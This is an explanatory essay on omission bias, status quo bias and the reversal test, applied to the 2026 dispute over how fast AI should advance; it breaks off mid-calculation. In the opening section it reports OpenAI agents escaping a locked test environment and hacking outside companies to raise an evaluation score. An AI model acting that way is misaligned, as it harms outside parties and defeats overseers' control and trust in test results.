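# Omission bias, status quo bias and the reversal test in judging the pace of AI development

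## What it means to judge the pace of AI, and where bias could enter

The pace of AI development is how fast AI capabilities advance or, equivalently, how soon a given capability arrives. Whether that pace should be faster, slower or left alone became a heated political question in 2026, and two common habits of judgment could lead people astray in answering it. People tend to judge harm that someone does more severely than equal harm that someone allows, which psychologists call omission bias when nothing justifies the difference. They also tend to favour what they see as the status quo, which is called status quo bias when the preference is unjustified. Some writers think these biases make people too reluctant to build advanced AI, while others think they make people too willing to let development continue as it is. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal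 test, in which anyone who objects to changing a quantity in one direction also considers the opposite change.

### A year's delay

Suppose a company could train a model much more capable than anything in use, and its directors have to decide whether to start now or wait a year. "Pace" here means the date the model arrives.

If they start now and the model goes wrong, people get hurt. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was harmed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could have done catastrophic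 damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over machines across the internet.

Waiting has victims too. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, a year's delay means that some patients die who would otherwise have been cured. These deaths are harder to picture than a disaster with a date and a culprit, because they are attributed to disease and nobody connects them with a decision about a training run.

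A crude sum shows what the choice turns on. Let D be the number of patients whom the model would have saved during the year of waiting, N the number of people a disaster would kill, and Δp the amount by which the wait lowers the probability of that disaster. Counting only deaths, waiting is better when

Δp × N > D.

The figures in this example are invented. If D is one million and the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, waiting is worth it when it cuts the probability of disaster by more than one in 8,000. If the disaster would kill ten million, waiting has to cut the probability by more than ten percentage points.

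The answer then depends on Δp, which nobody has measured and which varies with what people do with the year. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't give a figure.

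The sum leaves out a lot, including future generations, the chance that a rival builds the model anyway, and whether the directors cause a death or merely fail to prevent it. Many people think that last distinction matters a great deal.

### The terms

An omission occurs when someone doesn't do something they could have done, as opposed to an act (also called a commission). Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between doing harm and allowing it. For example, someone who drowns a swimmer does harm, while someone who watches from the bank as the swimmer drowns allows it. Most people think drowning the swimmer is worse, and a number of philosophers defend that judgment.

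Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harmful omissions to equally or less harmful acts, or to judge them more leniently, without a relevant reason. For example, a parent might refuse a medicine that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing their child, and so leave the child with an illness that has a two-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Both risks fall on the same child, so the parent cannot object that the medicine sacrifices one person to save another, and it is hard to find a good reason for accepting the larger risk.

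Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. An employee probably has this bias if she keeps a pension fund she would never pick from a fresh list, even though switching is free and takes a minute.

The default is what will happen if whoever is deciding does not intervene. It can differ from the present state, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a car rolling downhill at thirty miles an hour will be going sixty at the bottom if nobody brakes.

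AI development looks more like the car than the pension fund. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. The policy writer Samuel Hammond goes much further in a comment reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He predicts that once companies fully automate their research, a jump in capability that used to take three to six months will come at least every 24 hours. That forecast may well be wrong, but if AI is going to speed up in anything like this way, "leave things as they are" could mean keeping today's models, today's speed, or today's lack of rules, under which the speed climbs. Anyone who wants to keep today's speed would then have to intervene.

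This changes what "slower" means. Dean Ball, another policy writer whom thezvi quotes, signed a call for the means to slow AI down. The slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress slower than the default but much faster than it is today, so attachment to the present pace can hardly explain his view. thezvi observes that much of the disagreement over pace comes from different expectations about the default.

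A default is also only a forecast of what happens without intervention. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) uses "current status quo" for a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share and investors' money, and insists that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. The status quo he describes consists of rules and incentives, which a legislature can change.

### What an accusation of bias amounts to

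Calling a preference biased is a claim about what causes it or whether anything justifies it. That claim alone does not show that the preferred policy is wrong.

A legislator might vote for the year's delay purely because the thought of a machine killing people horrifies her, without ever considering the patients. Her colleague might consider them, carefully estimate Δp, and vote the same way. Only her vote comes from bias, but whether the delay is a good policy doesn't depend on why either of them voted for it. Once we know she is biased, we shouldn't treat the strength of her horror as evidence that delay is right. His estimate should still be judged on its merits.

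The same goes for a legislator who votes against the delay only to avoid being responsible for something. She too may have chosen the better policy by accident.

Both definitions contain the word "justifies" or "unjustified", so showing that people treat acts and omissions differently isn't enough to establish bias. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, some of that difference is sound moral judgment. Likewise, a person has a reason to keep an existing arrangement if change is expensive or hard to undo.

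### Who acts and who omits

Whether "build" or "wait" counts as the act depends on who is deciding.

| Who decides | Act | Omission | People the act may harm | People the omission may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | Builds the model | Leaves it unbuilt | Victims if the model goes wrong | Patients it might have helped |
| A legislature | Restricts development | Lets development run | Patients who wait longer for a cure | Victims if a model goes wrong |
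| An agency that must approve each model | Approves the model | Leaves it unapproved | Victims if the model goes wrong | Patients it might have helped |

In a legislature, omission bias and status quo bias both favour passing nothing. In a laboratory, they can favour opposite choices. Building a system is an action, so omission bias would favour holding back. But if the laboratory has already installed the chips and scheduled the training run, it will build the system unless somebody cancels the run, so status quo bias favours going ahead.

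The laboratory's omission may also not prevent much, because the dangerous model may arrive anyway if competitors do not hold back. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, meaning that each party does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by thezvi, rejects that description. Irving thinks the danger is already great enough that stopping alone is rational, and that one laboratory's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi does not go that far, but was less sure about disagreeing than two weeks earlier.

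The agency in the last row does not exist yet. A bill before Congress would create it and, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed. An official could then keep a model off the market by doing nothing. The law could therefore turn the same delay from something the government does into something it allows, even though the same patients would be waiting.

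Congress, meanwhile, has mostly not acted. By early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first call for a slowdown and no new laws. Omission bias would lead to this inaction, but so would having a president who resists regulation and a Congress that, as Cappelletti notes, has struggled to agree on much milder bills. The inaction is therefore weak evidence about anyone's psychology.

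### The dispute at the end of 2026

The argument over pace took its current form in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of the companies building the most capable ("frontier") models. They wrote that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and they left open when those tools should be used.

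In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, though he was explicit that pacing does not mean halting. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do want a halt. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Under the bill's lower threshold, a system qualifies if it can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to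 do so. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The White House preferred to leave matters to the companies, which signed a voluntary accord at a meeting on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. VandeHei and Allen report that one proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People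 must remain in control of the future* the same day. They believe AI should empower people and leave them in control, and they give this one belief as the reason both to keep building and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. He had already said of fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic", in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The suspicion about motive has some basis. Even Karpf, who wants more regulation, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, for the same reason that a biased preference can.

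Sacks's better argument, in remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, is that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. A law that covered only frontier developers would meet most of that objection, but it would also leave out the small downloadable models that VandeHei and Allen say have long worried safety advocates.

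Amodei also has critics who want a greater slowdown. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

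People who argue about the pace of AI do not share a definition of pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines it as choosing how fast development goes, speeding up when security allows and slowing down when institutions cannot cope, and complains that no one knows how to do this. Hardly anyone is asking for exactly today's speed. Sanders and Casar want development to stop for a while, Amodei wants it to go slower than it would by default, and leaving safety to the developers means accepting whatever speed they reach.

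## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

The reversal test comes from a debate about making people more intelligent. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine that scientists have found a safe and affordable way to do this, perhaps through genetic engineering. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, not whether the treatment might break some moral rule, such as a duty to respect people's rights.

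Nobody can calculate whether enhancing intelligence would make the world better. Smarter people might cure more diseases but also invent worse weapons, and even someone who knew all the consequences might struggle to say whether they were an improvement. People therefore rely on intuition, which may be biased. Many critics feel that enhancement would make the world worse. Some expect smarter people to get bored more quickly or become more competitive, and others fear that the enhanced would oppress everyone else. Supporters suspect these critics of being biased against anything new, but the critics can just as easily accuse supporters of the opposite bias.

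Bostrom and Ord also ask the critics whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence, if it could be done safely. Hardly anyone thinks so. But a critic who rejects both raising and lowering intelligence has to believe that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, and the critic ought to be able to explain it.

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. They are then asked about changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, they must explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

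The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives a more everyday example. If people object to raising a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles an hour, one can ask whether they would like to lower it to 50. If they object to that as well, they should be able to say what is so good about 60. The blog describes this as pretty banal, because people should justify their beliefs anyway. But usually the person proposing a change has to make the case for it, whereas the test makes the person resisting the change defend the present value.

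### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best

A local optimum is a value from which every small change makes things worse. On a hilly path where height represents how good the consequences are, the local optima are the hilltops. A walker who stops at a random point will almost certainly be on a slope, where a step one way leads up and a step the other way leads down.

To put this in symbols, let V(x) be how good things are overall when the quantity equals x. If V is smooth, a small change d alters it by about the slope times d:

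V(x + d) − V(x) ≈ V′(x)d.

A small increase helps and a small decrease hurts where the slope V′(x) is positive, and the reverse is true where it is negative. Small changes in both directions can be bad only where V′(x) is close to zero, and most curves have few such places.

The reversal test tends to be less decisive when the change is very large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 100 and V is a parabola that peaks at 50. Moving by one point makes things worse in both directions only if x is between 49.5 and 50.5, which is 1% of the range. Moving by 20 points makes things worse in both directions if x is between 40 and 60, which is 20% of the range. So someone who rejects both a huge increase and a huge decrease is making a much weaker claim than someone who rejects two tiny changes, and needs much less luck to be right.

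The argument also assumes that nothing has steered the quantity towards a good value. That may not be true of the speed limit. If engineers chose 60 after comparing accidents and journey times at 50, 60 and 70, it is no coincidence that 60 is about right. Bostrom and Ord say that their test may sometimes change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, and suggest that this is because people have more experience of thinking about economic changes and so may be less biased about them. Another possible reason is that governments choose tax rates, while nobody chose the average level of human intelligence.

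Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, build on this last point. Evolution, environment and social pressure determine most of our natural capacities, largely without regard to what we value. The results needn't be random or useless, but they are unlikely to be the best by our own standards. They conclude that there is some reason either to raise or to lower the natural level, provided the means are morally permissible. The argument does not show which direction is better, so someone who fails the reversal test about intelligence could respond by supporting enhancement or by deciding that people are already too clever.

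### Four ways to justify staying put

Opposing change in both directions can be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible justifications, though they think all four fail in the case of intelligence.

Someone who opposes both larger and smaller hearts can give a good answer to the reversal test by appealing to evolution. The average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have worked against people whose hearts were much too big or too small.

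Evolution may not have set human intelligence at the best level for people today. Large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, which may have limited the intelligence of our ancestors. These problems matter less to people who have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Modern life also rewards reading and arithmetic, which were no use on the savanna. Some useful traits may require several mutations at once, so they may never have evolved. And evolution favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, which can include a capacity for cruelty. Bostrom and Ord think the evolutionary answer succeeds only if four things are true: the trait serves the same purpose now as it did in prehistory, it involves the same trade-offs, evolution had time to reach the best value, and the trait affects well-being in the same way as it once affected reproduction.

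Another answer is that changing would cost too much. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units Americans use, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because switching would be so expensive. This answer works whenever the transition would cost more than people would gain from the new value over time, even if the present value isn't the best one.

Bostrom and Ord doubt that this is true of intelligence. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but they already do that for trivial reasons. They would also need to make this change only once, while the benefits would be permanent. But Bostrom and Ord admit that nobody can add up all the drawbacks and benefits exactly, and that status quo bias can distort people's guesses about them.

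A critic's third answer is that raising the quantity is too risky, even if it is probably too low. For example, if a small increase has a 90% chance of making things better by one unit and a 10% chance of making them worse by twenty, the expected result is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it is better to leave the quantity alone. If lowering it looks bad too, the critic has passed the test without claiming that the current value is a local optimum.

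Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning but point out that uncertainty alone isn't a reason to keep the status quo, since a change may also turn out much better than expected. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, apelike relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine. Greater intelligence might also reduce other risks, for instance by helping people to stop pandemics.

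Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, sees no good reason to think that the enhanced Australopithecus in the story of the tribe would be happier. Modern people live longer, but there is evidence that members of pre-industrial groups with uncomplicated lives are at least as happy as people in industrial societies. This objection is fair if only happiness counts. But Bostrom and Ord also value art and understanding for their own sake, so in their view the tribe could gain a great deal without becoming any happier.

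The last answer takes a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how a choice affects people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. On this view, the fact that enhanced people would have wonderful lives isn't by itself a reason to create them. This answer works best when a change would burden people alive today and mostly benefit people who would not otherwise exist.

But people alive today may well benefit from a cleverer next generation, which could cure their diseases and support them in old age. They could also take the treatment themselves. Almost everyone agrees that eating lead paint and becoming a little less intelligent would be foolish, so it seems odd to deny that becoming a little more intelligent would be good. An enormous increase is harder to defend on this view, because it might change someone so much that she was no longer the same person. Bostrom and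 Ord reply that children also change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them.

### Who passes and who fails

People can reasonably oppose making everyone four inches taller and also oppose making everyone shorter. Clothes, cars and buildings fit people of today's height, and replacing them would cost money for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord don't mean this as a realistic example (in practice, people have been getting taller because they eat better, which is good). They use it to show that the reversal test doesn't support every kind of enhancement.

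The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test for a different reason. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", meaning that they should accept children whose traits they did not choose. Applying the test means asking whether it would be better if parents had less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Sandel seems to think it would, so he doesn't have to explain why the present amount of influence would happen to be the best one. His view might be wrong, but status quo bias is a poor explanation of it.

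Bostrom and Ord are more critical of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether people had already extended them too far. It then said that it would not want to shorten lives, but that it did not consider the present average ideal either. It did not pursue the reversal question further. Bostrom and Ord object that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse needs to give an argument for that view.

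The test can also expose a weak argument for a conclusion that might be right. Søren Holm, a critic of enhancement whom Bostrom and Ord quote, suggests that greater intelligence raises a person's social status only if most other people don't get it too. He asks what would become of the status of Eton and Oxford if everyone could go there. If intelligence affected only status, V would be flat when everyone's intelligence changed together. But then making everyone slightly less intelligent would also do no harm. Anyone who would object to lead in the water supply because it lowers intelligence must think that intelligence is useful for something besides status.

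Sometimes the status quo is a local optimum. If we care only about equality and someone's welfare is exactly average, making that person either better or worse off creates inequality. We then have a reason to reject both changes that doesn't depend on a preference for the status quo. Bostrom and Ord describe this as a limit on using the reversal test to think about inequality.

### The poisoned water supply

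The double reversal test is for people who still oppose change in both directions. It starts with an imagined disaster in which a poison that causes mild brain damage has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water to drink. Scientists have just developed a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it.

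Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. As people's brains recover, the therapy will leave them more intelligent than anyone was before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for people to add more poison to the water, or have brain surgery, to keep their intelligence from rising. If they do neither, the consequences will be the same as if they had taken the enhancement without any poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking the enhancement would be good even if the disaster never happened.

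In the double reversal test, we suppose that a natural event is about to move a quantity in one direction, and ask whether people should intervene to cancel the change. We then suppose that the event is about to end, and ask whether they should undo the intervention. If they should intervene at first but not undo it later, there is a strong case for making the same intervention even without the event.

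With some invented scores, where average intelligence starts at 100, the two decisions look like this:

| What happens | Result if nobody intervenes | How to keep the score at 100 | What most people would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | The score falls to 95 | Take the therapy | Take the therapy |
| The poison disappears | The score rises to 105 | Damage people's brains | Leave things alone |

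Someone determined to keep the score at 100 would intervene both times, while someone who always preferred to leave things alone wouldn't intervene either time. Most people would presumably intervene only when the poison arrives, and the simplest explanation is that they would rather be more intelligent.

"Status quo" can mean either the present value of the quantity or the default. In the ordinary debate about enhancement, the two are the same, because intelligence stays roughly where it is if nobody does anything. A critic might therefore be attached to either one. In the poison scenario the two differ, because intelligence falls if nobody does anything.

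Bostrom and Ord claim that the double test already accounts for all four explanations for keeping the status quo. People who decide to leave the score at 105 do so after considering the risks of higher intelligence, the trouble of adjusting to it and the interests of everyone alive. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, that leaves intelligence far above today's level. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

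The double reversal test gives a different result for height. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, people might take growth hormone to prevent it. If the threat later disappeared, they might well stop taking the hormone, because they would have no use for the extra height. The test would then give them no reason to make everyone taller.

There is a gap in the argument, however, because poisoning oneself is unpleasant. Let C be the cost of getting the score back down from 105 to 100. Refusing to do so shows only that

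V(105) > V(100) − C.

If C is large, people would refuse even if the two scores were equally good. A fairer question would ask whether they would go back if doing so were free and painless. For intelligence, most people would probably still refuse, so this gap doesn't ruin the original example. It could matter a lot for something harder to reverse.

The transition costs of reaching 105 also matter. Christian Weidemann, one of two critics of the double test whom Clarke lists, raised this problem in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009). Weidemann thinks the double test is sometimes useful but can confuse matters, because people deciding about a real enhancement may need to weigh exactly these costs against the benefits. In the story, the disaster forces people to develop and take the therapy, so they have already borne most of the transition costs by the time they consider the higher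 score.

The best reply is that the people in the thought experiment still have some of the transition ahead of them. When the poison disappears, schools will have to change their curricula and families will have to adjust, just as they would after an ordinary enhancement. If people think the higher score is worth that trouble, a critic can't use the same trouble as an objection to enhancement. This reply leaves out the cost and danger of the treatment itself, which Bostrom and Ord assume are small. When they aren't small, the double test can show that a different value would be better without showing that the change is worth making.

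A person may also object to poisoning the water because it is a harmful act rather than because of its consequences. Bostrom and Ord admit that the distinction between acting and allowing could make a moral difference between their two scenarios, but their conclusion is only about consequences.

### Is it fair to shift the burden of proof?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks the reversal test is a trick. He points out that people who want action on global warming first had to produce evidence that the threat was real. In *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), he complains that Bostrom and Ord instead require people who don't want to prepare for a speculative technology to prove that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

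Clarke thinks the comparison with creationists fails because they are trying to avoid a huge body of evidence for evolution, and there doesn't seem to be any similar body of evidence that it is right to oppose enhancement. The test also requires an explanation only from people who say that both more and less intelligence would be bad, not from those who have no opinion about enhancement or think it is too remote to worry about.

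Nordmann's second complaint is that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. This is not quite fair, since they say explicitly that someone can oppose change because of transition costs without thinking the present value is the best. Nordmann concedes that this complaint doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double reversal test. But he thinks the double test shows even more clearly the deeper mistake of treating a human being as "a collection of parameters" that people can improve one at a time.

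Many traits and institutions have grown up around one another, so changing one alone can do harm even when changing several together would help. Taller people, for example, would need taller doors. But a critic can say this when answering the test, and V(x) is supposed to include every effect of changing x, including the effects on everything else. If greater intelligence made people lonelier, that would count against it. The objection that enhancement would change what people value is harder to answer, because the test assumes that we can judge the present and the future by the same standard. Nordmann doubts that people today have a standard they can apply to such different people.

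*Burden of proof in bioethics* gives a broader criticism of arguments of this kind. Writers on bioethics often make an initial case for a policy, say that opponents have the burden of proof, and conclude that we should accept the policy if the opponents fail to meet it. The article finds problems with this approach in several debates, including those about selling organs and human enhancement. The reversal test supports a more modest conclusion, because failing it only gives us "reason to suspect" bias. Bostrom and Ord go further and conclude that the case for enhancement is much stronger than most people realise, but that conclusion depends on their replies to the four explanations as well as on the test.

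Clarke's criticisms are friendlier. He thinks that the test needs to be reworded, that Bostrom and Ord should be clearer about the burden of proof, and that critics of enhancement can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord miss. He also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The test's wording includes a change "in the opposite direction" but doesn't specify how big either change should be. Someone might oppose raising intelligence by 50 points and also oppose lowering it by one point, without thinking that today's level is best. Perhaps they would welcome a rise of five points. Using small changes of the same size would fix this problem.

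The burden of proof is unclear because the test confuses why people hold a view with whether they can defend it. A clever person who is biased can pass by inventing an excellent argument afterwards, while an unbiased person who has noticed a real danger but can't describe it will fail. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they only claim to have found grounds for suspicion, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof of bias.

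The test does not limit critics to four answers, so they can give another if they have a good one. Some philosophers, for example, think it is reasonable to value things partly because they already exist. Bostrom and Ord say that the test applies in principle to any proposed change in a continuous quantity, but that its usefulness varies from case to case. It is least useful when the change is large or when someone has already chosen the present value carefully. It is also of little use when there is no opposite direction, as with a yes-or-no decision to legalise something.

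A stranger objection is that people might be better off keeping their bias. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that our preference for the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value, and questions trying to cancel it out. That may be true, but Bostrom and Ord's replies to the evolutionary argument apply here too. A sweet tooth helped people survive when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. A general preference for leaving things alone might likewise have been useful to our ancestors without being a good guide to decisions about genetic engineering.

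### Does the test change anyone's mind?

Bostrom and Ord claim that the reversal test removes any status quo bias, so people who change their minds after taking it must have been biased before. Researchers could check this by asking one group whether raising intelligence would be good, and asking a second group the same question after getting them to think about lowering it. No published experiment seems to have done this. Even if the second group favored enhancement more, that might be because they felt pressured or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

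*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* still recommends the reversal test as a tool for overcoming bias, and points out that some countries once banned coffee, which also improves thinking. The example makes it plausible that people resist new things and later get used to them, but it doesn't show that the reversal test would have helped.

Philosophers have used the double reversal test even less. Clarke described it as "rather complicated" and, as of 2016, knew of no published work in which a philosopher had applied it.

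There is more evidence about a related exercise, in which people imagine that the proposed change has already happened instead of considering the opposite change. Someone thinking of moving to a new city, for example, imagines already living there and asks whether she would move back. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes this exercise from Bostrom and Ord's reversal test.

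The best-known use of this exercise concerns the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people the illusion of a wonderful life. Many people say they wouldn't plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking whether people would unplug if they learned they had been in the machine all along, and guessed that most would not. According to the EA Forum entry, experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers largely supported this guess. These results suggest that people's answers depend on which life they think they already have, but they don't show that imagining the reverse improves judgment.

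Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured whether imagining the reverse reduces bias in AI language models rather than people. They wrote two versions of each of 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely either waits for the driver's permission or is about to do it unless the driver objects. If the driver does nothing, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second, so the researchers counted a model as biased if it recommended doing nothing in both. The eight main models, which included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, did this about 30% of the time on average.

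The researchers then asked the models to imagine the version with the opposite default before answering. On average, this increased the bias. Asking a model to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again also increased it, whereas asking it to state a moral principle first reduced it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that leans towards inaction early may use any further reasoning to defend that choice. Imagining the opposite default is different from Bostrom and Ord's test, which asks about moving a quantity the other way, and people may react differently from language models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that thinking about the reverse case will make someone less biased.

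## The view that reluctance to build advanced AI reflects bias

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, who proposed the reversal test with Ord twenty years earlier, objects to comparisons that treat AI as dangerous and life without it as safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

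Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die within months if she does nothing. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some critics of AI make, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy. A bypass operation might kill the patient today, so on any given day it is safer to put it off. But the risk of waiting adds up, and if the operation works she gains many years of better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on things like how dangerous it is and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

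The comparison works only if superintelligence is the cure. Bostrom expects it to speed up medicine so much that doctors could cure every disease and make old people young again. He accepts that if ordinary research, or some narrower kind of AI, produced a treatment for ageing first, people could reasonably wait much longer to build superintelligence.

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, makes a similar case without the surgery analogy. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he estimates that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high, because at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, and medicine couldn't have saved all of them. Still, even half that many deaths would be a terrible result for a policy that achieved nothing.

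Barnett would gladly wait a year for advanced AI to make human extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a decade for one percentage point. Counting deaths supports both judgments. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, far more than the 62 million who die in a year. One per cent is 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in a decade. A year's delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, assuming AI would have prevented every death that year.

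Barnett favours acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found out what went wrong and fixed it. That is a good reason to test AI in the real world, but this approach works only as long as people survive the mistakes. A commenter on Barnett's essay adds that society adapts more easily when technology changes gradually, but that doesn't support making it change faster. Barnett also wrote, in January 2026, that he saw no empirical basis for suspecting that the good behaviour of current models was a deceptive performance. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed that July, shows that good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what agents will do, though it doesn't show that these agents had been pretending to be good.

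### Who alleges bias, and who only counts costs

In the paper, Bostrom weighs the deaths from waiting against the deaths superintelligence might cause. He never mentions omission bias or status quo bias, and he doesn't apply the reversal test. He does think some intuitions are confused. For example, people who see little value in living past seventy may be thinking of the pain and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. In a footnote he also worries that people might keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who never feels ready for the cold water, but this is procrastination, which is different from judging harmful omissions too leniently.

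Barnett comes closer to alleging bias. He writes that caution is "not a costless or neutral stance" and that restricting AI is not an obvious default. He also complains that people bring up the next billion years when they argue about AI but almost never when they argue about housing or war. He is accusing them of inconsistency, which would be evidence of bias if AI were like housing in the relevant way. People who worry about extinction think it isn't, because extinction is permanent.

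In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that forcibly preventing AI companies from speeding up medicine is a harm. If a gunman stopped a surgeon from saving your life, you would say he had harmed you. Another commenter answered that the disease kills the patient. People can sue a factory that gave them cancer, but they can't sue an agency that turned down a grant for research that might have cured them. Who is right depends on whether preventing help counts as doing harm, which is a moral question that can't be settled by psychology.

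The gunman argument makes it harder to attribute support for a ban to omission bias, because if a ban is an act that kills patients, omission bias should make people oppose it.

Anyone who thinks that reluctance to build AI is a bias must also make a claim about psychology. The most plausible claim is probably that people treat deaths from disease as normal and count only the deaths that machines cause. For example, a woman might accept a 5% risk of dying in an operation that promised her centuries of healthy life, but reject the same risk for the same benefit from AI. If she can't point to any relevant difference between the two cases, she is probably biased. Much of the debate over Bostrom's paper is about how many relevant differences there are.

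### Why a 90% chance of extinction could raise life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their life. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

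Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

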